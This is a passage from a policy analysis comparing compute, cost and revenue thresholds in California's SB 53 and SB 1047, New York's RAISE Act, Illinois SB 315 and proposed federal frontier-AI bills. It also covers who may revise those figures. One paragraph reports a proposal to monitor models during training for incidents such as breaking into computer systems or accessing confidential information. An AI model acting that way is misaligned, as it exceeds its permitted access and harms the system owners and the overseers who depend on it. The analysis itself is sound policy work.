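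Limited hardware probably doesn't explain a shortfall. Single-site capacity kept growing quickly, and three of the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Labs may have chosen to use their compute for experiments, serving customers or several smaller models. The forecast assumed that the largest run would keep growing along with the money available for it, but a lab with efficient methods can profit without increasing its largest run in step with its budget.

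The forecasts also don't count exactly the models that the laws cover. Epoch AI includes only publicly known models that meet its notability standard, while SB 53 also applies to unreleased models. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one, whereas SB 53 can require a new transparency report for a substantially modified version. The laws could therefore apply to more models than the forecasts suggest. But overestimates of compute could add models that don't belong in the count.

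If 20 developers trained all 235 models, the states would regulate at most 20 companies and read at most 20 safety frameworks, although there would be many more transparency reports. Epoch AI warns that the growing number of models could make 10^26 hard to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years. This would be a bigger problem for a law that requires regulators to examine every model than for SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish documents.

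### How capable models stay below the line

More models are crossing 10^26 operations, but developers need fewer operations over time to achieve any given ability. At the sixfold annual decline that Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

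Some of the gain comes from how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. The extra training for o1 used little compute, and spending the same amount on more ordinary training would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from running o1 for longer before it answered.

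DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved even more sharply. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 10 percent at the start of reinforcement learning to 71 percent after 8,000 steps. A developer that had trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations could add 20 percent more in reinforcement learning and make the model much more capable. The total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, still below SB 53's threshold.

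Software built around a model can make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and files.

A training run of 10^26 operations, the states' threshold, may become ordinary. Scharre projected that the largest models could take 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so those models would use about 210 times the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models far behind the leaders and still miss efficient models close to them.

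### Drift over five years

The direction of drift depends on how developers respond to cheaper computing. Some may keep training models of the same size and save the money, while others may spend more each year. The final table compares these two cases from 2026 to 2031, assuming the price of 10^18 operations falls from $1.40 to $0.35 and inflation is 3 percent a year.

In the first case, developers repeat runs of the same size and their revenue rises at the rate of inflation. In the second, their budget for the largest run and their revenue both grow tenfold. A developer in the second case would need a budget of $3.5 million today to reach 10^26 operations in 2031, and $11.6 million today to meet SB 1047's inflation-adjusted cost test that year.

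The table leaves out algorithmic improvements, which weaken all of these tests. Even at Scharre's slower rate of improvement, matching a current 10^26-operation model in 2031 would take about 7.5 × 10^23 operations and cost roughly $260,000. A developer could train such a model without coming near any of the thresholds.

| Test | Threshold after five years | Same-sized runs, revenue rising with inflation | Budgets and revenue growing tenfold |
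|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test of 10^26 operations | Unchanged, but reaching it costs $35 million instead of $140 million | No change | Widens; the budget needed today falls from $140 million to $3.5 million |
| Cost test of $100 million, adjusted for inflation | $116 million, which buys 3.3 × 10^26 operations instead of 7.1 × 10^25 | Narrows | Widens; the budget needed today falls from $100 million to $11.6 million |
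| SB 1047's compute and cost tests together | Effective line rises from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^26 operations | Narrows | Widens, but less than the compute test alone |
| Running total of $100 million, not adjusted | Worth $86 million in today's money | Widens as spending adds up | Widens faster |
| Revenue test of $500 million, not adjusted | Worth $431 million in today's money | Widens slightly | Widens; the revenue needed today falls from $500 million to $50 million |
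| SB 53's upper tier, which requires the compute and revenue tests | 10^26 operations and $431 million in today's money | Widens slightly | Widens; a developer needs a budget of $3.5 million and revenue of $50 million today |

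## Revising the numbers, and who may do it

If training keeps getting cheaper, the thresholds will have to change to keep covering the same kinds of companies. In California, only the legislature can change them, and the same is probably true in New York. Earlier California bills would have given some of this power to an agency or to the attorney general.

### Who can change each number

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after, according to the summary on LegiPlex. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations. The agency could have raised or lowered the compute thresholds but not the dollar minimums, which would have changed only with inflation.

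The dollar minimums would have limited how far the agency could usefully lower the main compute threshold, but not how far it could raise it. At October 2026 prices, $100 million pays for about 5.3 × 10^25 operations on H100s, so lowering the threshold below that would have had no further effect. If the agency had lowered it to 10^25, for example, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have met the new compute test but, at about $57 million, failed the cost test.

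The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given the attorney general more freedom to revise the definition of a "large developer". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general could have rewritten it every year, and the 10^26 test would have applied until the first rewrite. But a new definition could not have included less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, unless the legislature passed another law. For example, if the attorney general had lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, the rule could have covered a company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but not a poorly funded start-up with an identical model.

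In September 2025, legislators replaced this power with an annual report in which the California Department of Technology recommends whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that these recommendations have no effect unless the legislature adopts them.

New York's amended act gives the state rulemaking authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. However, the 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the act itself, and general rulemaking power does not ordinarily let an agency replace a statute's numbers. Rules could still affect close cases by settling what the act leaves undefined, such as how to count a lab's sales through a cloud company.

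| Law or draft | Who could change the compute test | Who could change the financial test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Legislature, apart from automatic inflation adjustments |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general, within limits | The draft had no financial test until the committee's amendments |
| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Same |
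| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably only the legislature | Same |

### California's first review

The Department of Technology's first report is due by January 1, 2027. California's register of required reports lists that deadline but no completed report (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The California Department of Technology asked for comments on all three definitions by June 1, 2026. Its task is to check whether the definition of a frontier model still covers models at the frontier, whether frontier developers are at the frontier, and whether large frontier developers are well resourced. The department can therefore question the use of a revenue test as well as the $500 million figure.

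The comment deadline came before the Hugging Face incident in July and Anthropic's December disclosure about its models' training compute, so commenters could not have discussed either. The department can consider both because it has to assess recent evidence. The disclosure is especially relevant because it suggests that the current definition leaves out some frontier models.

The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the annual review as a response to the opposite problem, that the law could cover too many developers as more models cross 10^26 operations. One compute figure can't solve both problems, because raising it to 10^27 would remove many models that are no longer near the frontier but also exempt more of the efficient models that are near it.

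Even a good recommendation could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the department relies on comments received by June 2026, and the legislature adopts its advice in September 2027. An ordinary California bill passed then would take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a given model would by then take about one-seventeenth as many operations. The legislature could move faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

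The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a test of AI spending, the department might therefore have to recommend one for California. The attorney general would only have had to take federal thresholds into account.

The California Department of Technology's expertise may be limited, because its existing duties include approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the law's review criteria, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would do little harm, but replacing the revenue test with one based on research spending would make it harder for outsiders to verify who is covered.

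The legislature may revisit AI regulation in 2027 whatever the department recommends. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with legislators from January on a separate set of recommendations. These recommendations, from the Government Operations Agency, include independent testing at every stage of development, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. The Governor of California's announcement gives no compute or revenue threshold for the proposed standards. If the legislature adopts duties this heavy, thresholds will matter much more than they do under SB 53.

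### Fixed minimums and adjustable thresholds

A fixed dollar minimum gives small firms an exemption that an agency can't remove. Under SB 1047, a start-up that planned to spend no more than $8 million on any training run could have told its investors that its models would not be covered, however the agency changed the compute thresholds. If an agency can change every number, a start-up has to plan for possible new duties, even if the agency never imposes any.

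The same guarantee would have made the law slow to respond to new evidence. If tests had shown that an $8 million model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the agency could not have brought that model under the bill. The agency would have had to wait for the legislature, where companies that benefited from the exemption could have lobbied to keep it.

Agencies are open to lobbying too, and regulations usually attract less public attention than bills. An agency that can lower a threshold after a dangerous incident can also raise it after complaints from industry. This risk is a reason to limit the agency's discretion, but not necessarily to leave every revision to the legislature. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports narrow regulation, but still argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition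 of "frontier" as companies' capabilities grow.

A legislature could instead fix the revenue threshold at $500 million and let an agency set the compute threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27. A start-up with $40 million in sales would be sure to stay out of the upper tier, and the agency could respond to a disclosure like Anthropic's without waiting for a new law. But lowering the compute threshold for everyone would bring more start-ups into the lower tier, so the legislature might want to let the agency lower it only for high-revenue developers.

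This division of power would work better with a revenue test than with SB 1047's cost test. A model trained with fewer operations costs less, so a cost test tends to exclude the models an agency would want to cover by lowering the compute threshold. A developer's revenue doesn't fall just because it trains a model more efficiently.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

Anthropic's proposal would change who is covered. McCandlish supports a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. If "large" still means more than $500 million in annual revenue, those companies would have duties for models trained with a tenth of the compute that now triggers coverage, while smaller developers could keep the 10^26 threshold.

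The wording would matter, because a company must be a frontier developer to count as a large one. If legislators lowered the threshold only for large frontier developers, the change would cover Anthropic's smaller models as long as Anthropic had also trained one above the current threshold. It would not cover a rich company whose biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. To cover that company, the law would have to apply the revenue test first and then the lower compute threshold.

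Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most other developers, which makes simple self-interest a less likely explanation. But its position on state regulation is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, discusses a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress that would have overridden much state law. The post also reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

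Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

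These requests concern developers' duties, and adding duties would not by itself extend the law to smaller models. If California was right that the models in the Hugging Face incident fell below the compute threshold, a monitoring rule limited to frontier models would not have applied to them. The requested rule could have addressed that incident only if it covered all of a large developer's models, or if the state also lowered the threshold.

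One objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it would burden competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The technology executive Darren Kimura doubts that competitors could absorb such costs as easily. The state could reduce this problem by applying the new duties only to the upper tier. A developer with $600 million in revenue would still find them harder to afford than OpenAI would, but a start-up with $40 million would be exempt.

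Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. If that is the law's main purpose, excluding an important model undermines it even if the model never causes harm, because the state learns less about the model. They expect that early decisions about which companies the law covers will shape California's approach for years, which is a reason for the department to take its first review seriously.

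### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois's SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute lists as enacted, keeps California's basic structure. It defines frontier models by the 10^26 compute test and adds a revenue test for large frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies larger differences in the duties, such as independent audits for large frontier developers. Because the three states use similar definitions, developers would need a separate list of covered models for California if it alone lowered its compute threshold.

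U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. It would keep the 10^26 compute test but require even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in revenue. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the revenue threshold for large frontier developers is $500 million, the same as California's.

The federal draft would exempt a start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue, although the same company has the lower tier's duties under California's law. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois most, so the start-up might have no duties under either state or federal law. From 2028, a federal official would recommend changes to the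 definitions every year, much as California's Department of Technology does.

The same representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 operations. Its financial test is quite different. A large developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The tests look back over 36 months and include affiliates, according to the summary on PolicyRisk.

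If these figures are totals for the whole period, a lab that took in $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but in California's lower tier. A lab with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years would be in California's upper tier but would not be a large developer under the federal bill. A lab that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would not be a large developer under either rule.

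Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act because licensed private organizations would judge developers' safety frameworks, and the law itself would not set detailed technical standards. This would make safety practices easier to update but would not keep the compute threshold current. The act would also need a capable agency to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary without setting up a proper office. The earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for an existing federal AI center and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

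| Proposal or law | Compute test | Financial test | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10^25 | Large developers only | Developer must meet both |
| OpenAI's request | No new figure reported | No new figure reported | Adds duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue test for the upper tier | Compute alone for the lower tier, both for the upper |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | $50 million in revenue for all frontier developers, $500 million for large ones | Both at every level |
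| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for large developers; $5 billion and $10 billion for very large ones | All three for large and very large developers |

The July figures may not be final, because Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as a federal floor, which would presumably let states set stricter rules.

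A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in the state and meet thresholds for factors such as valuation, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Unlike a revenue test, a valuation test could cover a lab that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing to sell. However, a private company's valuation changes when it raises money, so whether it is regulated could depend on investor sentiment.

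### Four designs compared

The next table applies four designs to the same cases, with research spending shown separately from revenue. Full and basic duties are those of SB 53's upper and lower tiers, respectively. The lower-threshold design reduces the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations for any developer with more than $500 million in revenue and leaves the rules for others unchanged.

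The financial designs drop the compute test. One version imposes full duties on any foundation model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the other on any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The either-test design imposes full duties for a foundation model if training it took more than 10^26 operations or if its developer's group has more than $500 million in revenue.

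| Case | Both tests, as now | 10^25 for high-revenue developers | Revenue alone | Research spending alone | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with $10 billion in revenue and $5 billion in research spending; model of 3 × 10^26 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Same lab; model of 5 × 10^25 | None | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Lab with no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending; model of 2 × 10^26 | Basic | Basic | None | Full | Full |
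| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and $450 million in research spending; model of 2 × 10^26 | Basic | Basic | None | None | Full |
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending; model of 4 × 10^25 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Retailer with $80 billion in revenue and $50 million in research spending; model of 10^24 | None | None | Full | None | Full |

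Keeping both tests at their present levels would cost developers the least and cause the least disruption, because New York and Illinois use much the same definitions. It would also exclude the retailer, which has little to do with frontier AI. The main weakness is that the rich lab's 5 × 10^25 model would not be covered. Applying the lab's safety framework to that model and reporting incidents involving it would be voluntary, though a defender could argue that the lab will probably apply the framework anyway, since it already has the staff and procedures.

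**A lower threshold for high-revenue developers.** The 10^25 design covers that model without adding duties for the two start-ups. It would also cover models like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue released four additional covered models a year. The Future Society estimated that complying with stricter European rules would cost about $1.5 million per model. At that rate, the company would spend $6 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue. The same amount would be 0.06 percent of revenue for the lab with $10 billion.

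Better algorithms would soon make the new threshold outdated as well. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress, or about 28 months at the slower rate that Scharre uses. That is still enough time for the legislature to pass another revision, provided the first one takes effect quickly. Legislators could also choose a lower figure, such as 10^24, but then a run costing about $2 million could require a full set of risk summaries. The lab with no revenue would also remain in the lower tier, even though it spends $1.5 billion a year on research.

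**Revenue or research spending alone.** A revenue test without a compute test would cover every foundation model from a rich developer, however efficiently the model was trained. But it would also require the retailer to publish a framework for catastrophic risk because of its grocery sales. *More on SB 53* points out that SB 53 already counts company-wide revenue. That matters less while a compute test excludes most such companies. Counting only AI revenue would help the retailer, but that revenue would be hard to calculate for a company like Google, which uses AI to improve products funded by advertising.

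The research-spending test excludes the retailer and imposes full duties on the well-funded lab with no sales. It also remains more reliable when algorithms improve, because a lab that trains a model more cheaply can spend the savings on more research. But it misses the start-up that spends $450 million, even if it has trained a very capable model.

Spending is harder to check than revenue. Public companies report their total research costs but don't have to separate AI research from the rest. A developer near the threshold could try to classify research computing as a cost of serving customers. The state could define the categories and require companies with large AI budgets to file annual declarations, but it would need staff who could audit them.

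A law that applied to any company meeting either test would cover more of the cases than any other design, but it would also impose the greatest burden. The retailer and the $40 million start-up would both have full duties, even though the start-up is one of the few companies that the revenue test now helps.

A legislature could avoid much of that drawback by imposing basic duties on developers that meet either test and full duties on those that meet both. The start-up would keep its current duties, and the retailer would have only basic ones. The rich lab would also have basic duties for its 5 × 10^25 model, so it would have to report qualifying incidents involving the model. It would not have to publish a risk assessment for that model, as it would under the 10^25 design.

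None of these designs covers the start-up with a 4 × 10^25 model, however dangerous the model is. A compute threshold of 10^25 for every developer would cover it, at least in the lower tier. But that threshold would also apply to a company whose largest training run cost only $19 million. Testing models for dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but the state would need a way to find small developers that had never tested their models.
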